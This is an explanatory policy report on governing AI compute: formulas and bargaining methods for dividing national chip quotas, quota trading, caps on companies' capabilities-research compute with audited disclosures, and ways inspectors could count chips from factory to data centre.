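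Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate what it calls a Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the idea on 30 November 2026, warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments that stayed out of the Paris Call, so the compact could reach them. But they could probably agree to everything on the list without giving up any chips.

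## What would different formulas give each state?

None of the three detailed treaty proposals gives each country a share of the world's compute. Negotiators who wanted national shares could haggle over each number, or they could agree on a formula. The usual kind is a weighted average of each state's share of several factors, such as national income and population, with weights that add up to one:

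State's share = *w*₁ × (its share of factor 1) + *w*₂ × (its share of factor 2) + …

The formula only divides a total, which the parties have to set separately.

The League of Nations never agreed on weights for armies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has a weighted formula for its members' quotas, but the actual quotas differ a good deal from the formula's results.

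### The IMF's formula

An IMF member's quota determines how much it pays in, how many votes it has and how much it can borrow. The quota formula gives GDP a weight of 50%, openness 30%, variability 15% and international reserves 5%, according to *How member countries' quotas are determined* (2012), a blog post that appears to reproduce the fund's own explanation. Openness reflects a country's payments to and from the rest of the world, and variability reflects how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. GDP is measured 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices.

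The IMF then compresses the results by raising them to a power slightly below one:

Calculated share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Finally, it rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Compression helps small members a little. If one country's weighted average is 20 times another's, its calculated share is only about 17 times as large. IMF staff have also tried powers of 0.925 and 0.975, which would change that ratio to about 16 and 18.6 respectively.

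The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains that members settled the IMF's current quota shares in a 2010 review and that these do not match what the formula produces. As of September 2026 the United States had 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14% and China 6.08%, according to HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026). China's economy is about 4.6 times the size of Japan's. Votes follow quotas closely, but every member also gets the same number of basic votes. In 2023 members agreed to raise every quota by 50%, which would leave the shares as they are, but the increase had not taken effect by October 2026.

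A new IMF quota formula needs 85% of the votes, so the United States alone, or European countries together, can protect their shares by blocking one (Boston University, 2025). The United States and the BRICS countries, which include China, India, Brazil and Russia, both say they want a new formula. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October 2026 that any change in shares should be based on one, while he was still seeking approval from Congress for the 2023 increase (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*). The BRICS countries want a formula that protects the poorest members' shares (Rediff, *BRICS finance chiefs push for greater emerging market representation in IMF*, 2026). But every option examined in Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* would greatly increase China's share, which makes American consent less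 likely.

The World Bank has the same difficulty. China holds about 6% of its shares, less than half of what the bank's formula suggests, according to The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*. Western officials have held up changes, saying that members have not reached consensus and that China lacks transparency. Vestergaarde and Wade, in a paper on the bank's voting reforms, add that Japan was determined not to let China overtake it, and that the bank's rules let any shareholder veto a reduction in its relative share. A compute treaty with a similar rule would keep its first quotas more or less permanently, whatever its formula.

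Compute quotas would probably be harder to agree on than IMF quotas. A larger IMF quota gives a country more votes but also requires it to pay more into the fund, so its government has some reason to hesitate before asking for one. A larger compute quota would cost nothing until the country bought chips, so every government would ask for more.

### A worked example

The calculation below is an illustration, not anyone's proposal. It divides 10 million H100e among the United States, China and the other six G7 states (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), so each percentage point equals 100,000 H100e.

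The figures for existing stock come from an October 2025 count of known chip clusters in Epoch AI's data. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,079,000 H100e in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 states. The count is far from complete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than the count for the whole United States. The Chinese figure is a lower bound, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million, including chips rented abroad.

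Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. This newer estimate has no separate figure for the other G7 states, so the example uses the older count. Between the United States and China alone, the split is 82 to 18 in the older count and 88 to 12 in the newer one.

The other inputs are GDP and population. In 2025, GDP was about $31 trillion in the United States, $20 trillion in China and $21 trillion in the other six states together. The United States has about 340 million people, China has about 1.4 billion and the other six states together have about 445 million.

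Vulnerability is the least reliable input. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States, so the United States scores 1 and China 2.7. The other G7 states score 2, which is a guess.

| Share of the total (%) | United States | China | Other G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known stock | 77.7 | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Equal division, three parties | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
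| Equal division, eight states | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| GDP | 43.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| Population | 15.6 | 64.1 | 20.4 |
| Vulnerability | 17.5 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| Mix of stock, GDP, population and vulnerability, 25% each | 38.5 | 39.0 | 22.6 |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

The American quota ranges from 1.25 million H100e to almost 7.8 million. The result of equal division depends on who counts as a party. The six smaller G7 states get a third of the total if they negotiate as one party and three-quarters if they negotiate separately.

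The differences within the G7 are just as large. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Italy had no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation in June 2026. A formula based on stock would give Italy almost nothing, while one based on GDP would give it about 350,000 H100e. Compression would not raise Italy's stock-based quota, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

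### What one weight is worth

The mix in the last row gives the United States and China almost identical quotas only because of the particular weights it uses, so the near-equality doesn't show that the mix is a fair compromise. The next table varies the weight on existing stock and divides the remaining weight equally among the other three factors.

| Weight on stock | United States (%) | China (%) | Other G7 (%) |
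|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.6 | 43.4 | 26.0 |
| 25% | 38.5 | 39.0 | 22.6 |
| 40% | 46.3 | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| 70% | 62.0 | 25.6 | 12.4 |

Each 10-point increase in the weight on stock raises the United States' quota by 5.2% of the total, or about 523,000 H100e. About 298,000 of these come from China's quota and about 225,000 from the quotas of the other G7 states. A party gains from more weight on a factor if its share of that factor is larger than its average share of the others, so negotiators would face the same kind of dispute over weights as the League did over armies.

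The allotments also depend on guessed exposure scores. If the other G7 states were as exposed as China, with a score of 2.7 instead of 2, they would gain about 178,000 H100e under the equal mix. That is more than twice the October 2025 count for all six countries together.

### Can the factors be measured or gamed?

| Factor | Can the parties measure it? | How a government could game it | Whom it favours |
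|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Only in part | Buy chips before the baseline date | United States |
| Equal division | Yes | Bring in allies as separate parties | Small states |
| GDP | Yes, but in two ways | Argue for the more favourable measure | United States at market rates, China at purchasing power |
| Population | Yes | Hardly at all | China |
| Vulnerability | No agreed measure | Stay dependent or exposed | China and some US allies |

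Even with a complete list of chips, states could disagree about how to measure stock. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on slower models (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Counting chips rather than computing power would nearly double its share. Counting only very large data centres would be easier to check but would hurt China, which has only three of the 60 largest sites worldwide (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*). The chips at a site may also serve users in another country (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

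GDP looks more objective, but governments would have to choose between two ways of measuring it. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times as large as China's. At purchasing power parity, China has 19.61% of the world economy and the United States 14.83%, according to *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the partisan Bulgarian site Pogled.info. If the two countries divided a quota by GDP, the United States would get 61% by the first measure and 43% by the second. Market rates seem the better choice for a country that has to buy its chips at world prices, but China makes some of its own. Also, if AI makes an economy grow faster, a formula based on GDP will give more compute to countries that already have a lot of it.

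Population is easy to measure and hard to fake, but it suits only some uses of compute. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running models rises with the number of users in each country, whereas the cost of developing a model does not. A country of ten million people needs the same training run as a country of a billion to get the same model. Negotiators could therefore allot inference compute by population and training compute by another factor, if inspectors could tell the two apart.

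### Racing to the baseline

A formula based on stock rewards governments for building before the baseline date. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If China's capacity grew at that rate for one year while the others' stayed the same, China's share of the known stock would rise from 17% to 40%.

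More likely, everyone would rush to build. The shares might then change little, but the baseline would be much higher. Suppose governments agreed to halve their holdings, as measured one year after the agreement. If capacity kept growing at the usual rate until then, they would have 65% more compute after the cut than when they agreed to it.

A country can install many chips in a year. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. By December it was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200s, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At Epoch AI's conversion rate of about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 250,000 H100e, more than the October 2025 count found in all of China. Building a data centre from scratch takes longer, about 24 months in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Germany was the slowest of the ten countries the study compared.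 A baseline date announced a year ahead would therefore favour countries where data centres were already under construction.

Governments could avoid a race by choosing a date in the past, but they would argue about which one. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States received 60% to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024. That share rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. American negotiators would therefore want the latest possible date, while Chinese negotiators would want an early one.

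Averaging over several years, a common way to smooth economic data, would hardly help. If stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the last year accounts for 72% of a three-year total. Old data would also be a problem. The IMF (2025) updated its quota data in September 2025 with figures through 2023. That delay matters little for most economies, but the world's stock of AI compute grows elevenfold in two years at the recent rate.

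A baseline should also exclude chips that are only planned. A ranking on Voronoi, a website for charts, puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be more than 120 times as fast as an H100, so the ranking presumably includes planned data centres. If a treaty counted those too, governments could raise their quotas by announcing data centres they hadn't built.

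On the other hand, a formula based on stock gives governments a reason to declare chips that they might otherwise hide, but smuggled chips complicate this. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To get credit for these chips, Beijing would have to admit that it had them, and Washington would be reluctant to reward the smuggling with a larger quota.

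### Who counts as vulnerable?

The argument for including vulnerability is that equal compute does not make countries equally secure. A state may import all its chips, have an unreliable power grid or keep its data centres within range of a neighbour's missiles. There is no agreed way to add up such different dangers.

Researchers use "vulnerability" to mean different things. The Epoch AI figure used above concerns exposure to shocks in the supply of chips, such as the loss of Taiwan's factories. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* examines how well countries could withstand such a loss, and concludes that those best able to do so have an advantage in strategic competition. Abecassis and colleagues are more concerned about access to AI itself. In their view, a state that adopts American or Chinese models becomes dependent on them, while a state that avoids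 them falls behind economically and militarily. By that reasoning, almost every country outside the two leaders is vulnerable whatever it does, so the factor would do little to distinguish among them.

If a vulnerability score measures damage relative to the size of a state's economy, negotiators could multiply it by GDP to estimate the total damage. In the example, this would raise the American share of vulnerability from about 18% to 24% and lower China's from 47% to 43%.

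The worst problem is that governments would have an incentive to stay vulnerable, because they would lose part of their quota if they built their own chip factories or moved their data centres out of range. China's case would be especially contentious. The most obvious threat to Taiwan's chip factories is a Chinese attempt to take the island, so the United States would be granting China extra compute to compensate for a crisis that China might start. A larger quota would not remove the danger either, since a country that imports its chips would have to import more of them to use it.

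Some kinds of vulnerability would be better dealt with directly. A treaty could guarantee supplies of replacement chips, for instance, or forbid attacks on declared data centres. Negotiators could then leave vulnerability out of the formula and avoid having to measure it.

### Dividing the gain from a deal

The mathematician John Nash proposed another way to divide things in 1950. It leaves aside which facts about a party ought to count and starts from what each would have if the talks failed. Nash showed that a few plausible conditions lead to a single outcome. For example, no other deal should be better for everyone, and parties in identical positions should get the same. The outcome that satisfies these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

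(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)

Here *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it would have without one. The answer is simple if the payoffs are linear, meaning that a party values each extra chip as much as the last. With equal bargaining power, each party gets its no-deal value plus an equal part of the gain:

Quota = no-deal value + (total − sum of all no-deal values) ÷ number of parties

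In a compute treaty, the no-deal value can be expressed in chips as the smallest quota that a party would accept instead of continuing the race. It may be well below the number of chips that the party expects to own, because racing is expensive and possibly dangerous. Suppose each party would settle for 80% of what the known-stock formula would give it. The 10 million H100e would then divide as follows, in rounded figures:

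| Thousand H100e | No-deal value | Equal part of the gain | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6,215 | 667 | 6,881 |
| China | 1,330 | 667 | 1,997 |
| Other G7 | 455 | 667 | 1,122 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The United States gets nearly 69% of the total, China 20% and the other G7 states together 11%. All three parties gain the same number of chips from the deal, but the American quota is only 11% more than the United States would get without a deal, while the other G7 states get more than double what they otherwise would.

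Bargaining power affects these quotas less than the no-deal values do. If the United States took half of the gain and the others a quarter each, its quota would rise only from 6.9 million to 7.2 million H100e.

On these assumptions, the United States would refuse any share below about 62%, and only the known-stock formula in the first table would give it that much. In a mix of the four factors, stock would need a weight of at least 70%. If a series of accidents made the US government so afraid of the race that it would accept 40%, the weight on stock could fall to 28%. A change in how the US government saw the danger would therefore do more to make a formula acceptable than any argument about population or GDP.

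There may also be no split that both governments would accept. If American leaders would accept no less than 8 million H100e and Chinese leaders no less than 3 million, they cannot agree on how to divide 10 million. This could easily happen if both governments expect to win the race.

Nash's method is no harder to game than a formula. With three parties, each extra million H100e of no-deal value raises a party's quota by two-thirds of a million. A government could raise its no-deal value by building more chips before the talks. It could also overstate it, because outsiders cannot check how well the government privately expects to do without a deal. The number of parties matters here too. If the six smaller G7 states bargained separately, the gain from a deal would be split eight ways instead of three, and their combined quota would rise from 1.1 million to almost 2 million H100e.

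The assumption of linear payoffs is doubtful. A government might value its first 100,000 chips much more than its last 100,000. Rivals also care about who is ahead, so the United States may count an extra chip for China as a loss even if the US quota stays the same. The more the countries care about their relative positions, the less they can both gain by changing the division, and the more a deal depends on the costs and dangers it would let them avoid.

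### Trading quotas and paying for consent

Under most formulas, some states would get more quota than they could use. If Italy received 350,000 H100e because of its GDP, it would have to build data centres and buy chips to use that quota. A treaty could let Italy sell or lease its unused quota to a country with data centres ready to run, so the compute would go to whoever valued it most. The original division would still matter, but more for how much each state earned or paid than for how much compute it had.

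Countries have traded national limits before. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, let industrialised countries trade their greenhouse gas allowances. It used 1990 as the baseline for most of them. Industry in Russia and Ukraine collapsed after that year, so both had large surpluses to sell. Buyers could use these to meet their targets even though the sellers had done nothing new to cut emissions. Selling unused compute quotas would have the same effect. If Italy left its quota unused, the world would have 350,000 fewer H100e in use than the treaty allowed, whereas selling it would let buyers use the full amount.

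Trading quotas is riskier for compute than for greenhouse gases, because a chip is more worrying in a rival's hands than in a neutral country's, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Under the GDP formula, the United States gets 43% and China 28%. If the other G7 states sold their entire quotas to the United States, it would have 72%, or 2.6 times as much as China. China would probably insist on a ban on such sales or a limit on how much any one country could buy. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe similarly stopped the Soviet Union from taking its whole alliance's allowance of tanks.

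Short leases would be less concerning than permanent sales, but a buyer could train a model during the lease and keep the model afterward. An exchange would have to record who held a quota at any given time, or two countries could both claim it.

Smaller states might do better to pool their quotas than to sell them. Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries outside the two leaders build frontier models together, because most of them cannot afford to train one alone. Under the equal mix in the worked example, the six other G7 states would have about 2.3 million H100e between them, somewhat more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though leading developers have grown since then. China could object to pooling for the same reason it could object to sales, particularly if the group shared its models with the United States.

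Side payments could also persuade a country to accept a smaller quota than it thought fair. In the bargaining example, China gets about 2 million H100e but could argue that its GDP entitles it to 2.8 million. The missing 780,000 H100e would cost about $24 billion at the 2025 H100 price of roughly $31,000. America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, so the sum is affordable. But the price of the chips is only a rough guide to the payment, because China would be giving up the right to use the chips, not the chips themselves.

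Other concessions might be more persuasive than money. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because the United States agreed not to fortify the Philippines and Guam. The United States could similarly offer China easier access to chip-making equipment or to American AI models. But many governments dislike the idea that a country can buy standing. The BRICS finance ministers said in September 2026 that voluntary contributions to the IMF should not affect quotas or votes, according to Rediff.

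A treaty could change the weights over time to address the objection that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Neither money nor technology would address that objection. If the formula began with existing stock alone and moved 10 points of weight to GDP each year, the American share would fall from 78% to 43% over ten years, while China's would rise from 17% to 28%. China would still be second unless its economy overtook America's, but the gap would be much smaller. The United States would have a stronger reason to leave the treaty each year, and China would have to decide at the start whether to trust it to stay.

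## Could the limit fall on developers instead of states?

Whatever formula set a country's quota, its government would still have to divide the chips among companies, which use most of them. It could allot them by past use, auction them or give every company an equal share. The table shows how a hypothetical quota of 3 million H100e could be divided among one newcomer and three established developers that together already use 4 million.

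| Thousand H100e | In use now | Quota by past use | Quota by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2,400 | 1,800 | 750 |
| Company B | 1,200 | 900 | 750 |
| Company C | 400 | 300 | 750 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 750 |

Established companies would probably object least to quotas based on past use, since each would give up the same quarter of its compute. But the newcomer would get nothing and would have to buy quota from competitors, who have good reason not to sell. Holding some quota in reserve would help a little. When the United States capped sulphur emissions from power plants in the 1990s, it gave out most allowances according to the fuel each plant had burned in the 1980s, but held back nearly 3% for auction. The government would also have to choose whether to count the chips a company used or the chips it owned. Counting owned chips would give cloud companies the quota for chips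 they rent to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of those cloud companies build competing models.

Equal shares favor the newcomer most, and it could lease out whatever it could not use. Company A would have to switch off more than two-thirds of its chips. It would also have a strong incentive to split in two, because each of the five resulting companies would get 600,000 H100e, giving A's two halves 1.2 million between them.

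A newcomer could buy permits at auction without a track record, but it would need enough money. If a permit cost $5,000 per H100e, a start-up that wanted 50,000 would pay $250 million, on top of about $1.5 billion for the chips. Established companies could outbid it, and might buy more permits than they needed just to keep it out, so the government would have to limit how many one bidder could hold. Start-ups already struggle to get compute. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and that suppliers want longer contracts and larger down payments. Selling one-year permits and letting buyers pay in instalments would make it easier for start-ups to take part in an auction.

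### Limits on a company's research

Instead of capping each country's total compute, governments could apply one rule to every large developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests regulating a company once its compute or annual spending on AI research passes a certain level. Most compute rules, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, apply to individual models. But some risks, such as an insider sabotaging a company's safety systems, have little to do with any one model.

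Interest in such limits grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea the same day. People usually call this "pacing", to distinguish it from a halt. Two months later, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what the word meant or how pacing would work.

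Companies that agreed on limits among themselves could also face problems under US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A limit imposed by law would largely avoid this problem.

Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November through the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The scheme would cap the share of compute that each company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would disclose what they use their compute for, and independent auditors would check the figures.

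### From the log to the audit

Each company would first log every job run on its chips and the GPU-hours it used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). For a research job, the log would record who was responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's job, it would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results would be used in training. The company would also keep a transcript of the customer's job, unless it had promised the customer zero data retention.

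The company would then convert the hours into a common unit such as H100e, estimate how much compute had sat idle, and use AI and human reviewers to classify the rest. "Capabilities" work would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This would cover algorithm experiments, data preparation, training better models, and running existing models to help with any of these.

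The company would publish the totals about every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give two made-up examples, one without a cap and one in which capabilities work takes 20% of compute.

| Share of a company's compute (%) | No cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Other customer work | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
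| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The company would also publish its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If the company had misclassified a tenth of the compute outside that category, all 30 draws would miss it with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it had misclassified only 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time, although a new sample every two weeks would probably find it within a few months. Sampling works only if readers can tell from a description what a project was really for.

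Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later move to financial disclosures or direct regulation. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so it now has to make financial disclosures to public investors. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully if they have to vouch for the figures.

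One AI company has given outside reviewers limited access. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic had invited METR and redacted much of the published report to protect commercial secrets and to avoid showing others how to speed up. Auditors enforcing a cap would need to see such secrets regularly, including at companies that did not want them there.

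### What a 15% cap might achieve

In a version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) give a rough estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. By that they mean a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use the time to agree on something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

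A simple calculation suggests why the delay might be about that long. In the example without a cap, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, counting the customer work that feeds into training. Suppose the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022. The time until 15% of the larger total equals the original 66% is:

ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 1.2 years, or about 15 months

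The cap would therefore keep the compute available for capabilities research about 15 months behind where it would otherwise be. AI progress doesn't track research compute exactly, so the delay in capability could be longer or shorter. The delay would shrink if compute grew faster, or if companies actually spend less than 66% on capabilities now. Because the cap is a percentage, research compute would keep growing along with the total.

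The audit would have to work even when companies misreport, which they could be tempted to do if they feared losing ground to rivals. Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough for this. They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying to get around the cap. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. By the calculation above, this would reduce the delay from about 15 months to between 11 and 12. The cap would still have most of its effect. But the 6% is a target for a system that no one has built, and Dean and Larsen are "not very confident in any given detail" of their proposal.

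Capping research compute has an advantage over delaying large training runs because it also slows work on algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if researchers keep improving their algorithms during a delay, the unused improvements pile up. Others could steal them in the meantime, and progress could jump when training resumes. Anthropic's own slowdown has this weakness. The company postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay.

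A percentage cap would be hard on newcomers. A company with 2 million H100e could use 300,000 for capabilities research, but a start-up with 20,000 could use only 3,000. If the start-up had no finished model yet, it would have few customers to serve with the other 17,000. The obvious remedy is to apply the cap only to companies above a certain size, as the Carnegie Endowment's approach would allow. The blogger felipecalerof instead proposes a fixed limit on each company's total research compute, with a progressive tax below it, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* A fixed limit would restrict the largest companies most and leave small ones room to grow.

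A percentage cap would avoid the need for a formula to allocate compute between countries, but it would also preserve their current ranking. If American and Chinese companies all kept to 15%, the ratio of American to Chinese research compute would stay roughly the same, so China could object that the cap kept it in second place. If only American companies had to comply, they would lose some of their lead but probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

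### Which research counts?

Some research makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which made chatbots far more useful. Dean and Larsen would count all such work as capabilities research. This would keep developers from avoiding the cap by labeling capabilities research as safety research, but it would also limit some safety research.

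Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They would exempt some work so that companies could spend their remaining compute on safety and so that outsiders could use models, which spreads power and information more widely. In doubtful cases they would count the work as capabilities, since wrongly exempting something that speeds up AI does more damage than wrongly counting something that doesn't. If auditors still found the line too hard to draw, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for safety research and product development.

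They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That may be a mistake, because testing a good idea can take little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubts that compute caps alone would do much to slow such innovation. However, the compute required for the improvements that took significant resources has doubled every year, so a cap could affect such improvements more over time.

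An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), largely avoids the problem of definition. It suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research. Auditors would not have to judge whether the safety research was really about safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all of its code and results and so would gain little advantage over rivals from it. But these minimums leave only 5% for everything else, a much tighter limit than 15%.

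Another option in the same proposal is to restrict which models can help with research. A company might be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so that its newest AI could not immediately start building the next one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a delay come later. To enforce a delay, auditors would still need a full account of the company's compute to check that the new models weren't running anywhere else.

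### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would shift compute only if the risk became serious. Its proposal starts by specifying which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for them. If companies passed the threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models for more people, developing new applications, or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

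The main attraction of a conditional cap is that people who disagree about the danger could all support it. According to the institute, Anthropic's tests suggest that AI progress has sped up, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no such change as of August 2026. If the intelligence explosion never comes, a permanent cap will have needlessly slowed economic growth and the search for new medicines, whereas a conditional one will have done little harm. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the institute, are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They worry in particular that governments would regulate badly.

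How well a limit on developers works depends largely on who sets the threshold. Lifland and colleagues considered a rule that each company must keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month. A company just under that limit all year would create a total risk of about 11%, which few people would call safe. Lifland and colleagues think a good version of this rule would be ideal, but concede that risk assessments are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

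The threshold also has to leave time to act. The institute cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If officials needed seven months to set up logging and audits after companies crossed the threshold, AI might by then be able to do tasks twice as long. A conditional cap therefore needs a working disclosure system before anyone knows whether the cap will be necessary. The institute accepts the need to prepare. Its proposals include a demonstration data centre where outsiders could verify everything, as well as at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI.

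The choice between the two versions of the cap is less urgent than it seems, because companies could start making voluntary disclosures now, whichever version a government eventually chose. These disclosures would show how much companies really spend on capabilities.

### Projects that no company reports

All these schemes rely on companies' records, which do not include a government's own projects. Judging by Maven's use, the records may omit only a few hundred chips if an army runs a copied model on its own machines. A state laboratory that trained its own frontier model would leave a much larger gap. A cap on companies could encourage such projects, because it would not slow government researchers, who could also hire people the companies no longer needed.

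Military work in a company's own data centres would at least appear in its log, presumably as customer work. But much of it is secret, and an auditor without security clearance could not check how the military was using the chips. If it was using them to develop better models, the company's published share for capabilities would be too low.

The US and Chinese governments would each worry about the other's secret projects. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, "(unpaced) [Chinese Communist Party]-associated projects will pull ahead". China could raise the same concern about Pentagon projects. The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' AI compute without their cooperation.

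Auditors could estimate the gap by subtraction. If a country had 10 million H100e and its companies' audited logs accounted for 9 million, someone else would have the other million. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a million H100e could perform 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, so even a small percentage of a country's chips could support a serious secret programme. But auditors would need a count of the country's chips that did not come from the companies' logs.

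## How could inspectors count each state's chips?

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so an independent count could begin at their factories, where inspectors could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. Finding the millions of chips sold before anyone kept such records is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the proposed methods in July 2026, think existing methods are good enough for new chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as treaties try to control smaller amounts of compute.

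### From factory to data centre

A chip factory makes many processors at once on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant then joins the good ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates the packaging of frontier AI chips, and no other company can yet match its scale or yield. Inspectors would do better to count chips after packaging and testing than to count parts, because many parts are defective. For example, only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

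Inspectors would need to record each chip's model as well as its serial number, because models differ in performance. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market. Those chips add up to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But the H20 has unusually fast memory, which arguably makes it better than the H100 at running trained models, so a quota measured in H100e would understate its capacity for that work.

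Chips go from the packaging plant to server makers, and then to distributors, cloud companies and other buyers. Inspectors could compare the chip maker's sales with customs records and with the equipment at the buyer's sites. Investigators have already made this kind of comparison for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 gives investigators a reason to ask where those chips are, but it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none of them reached China.

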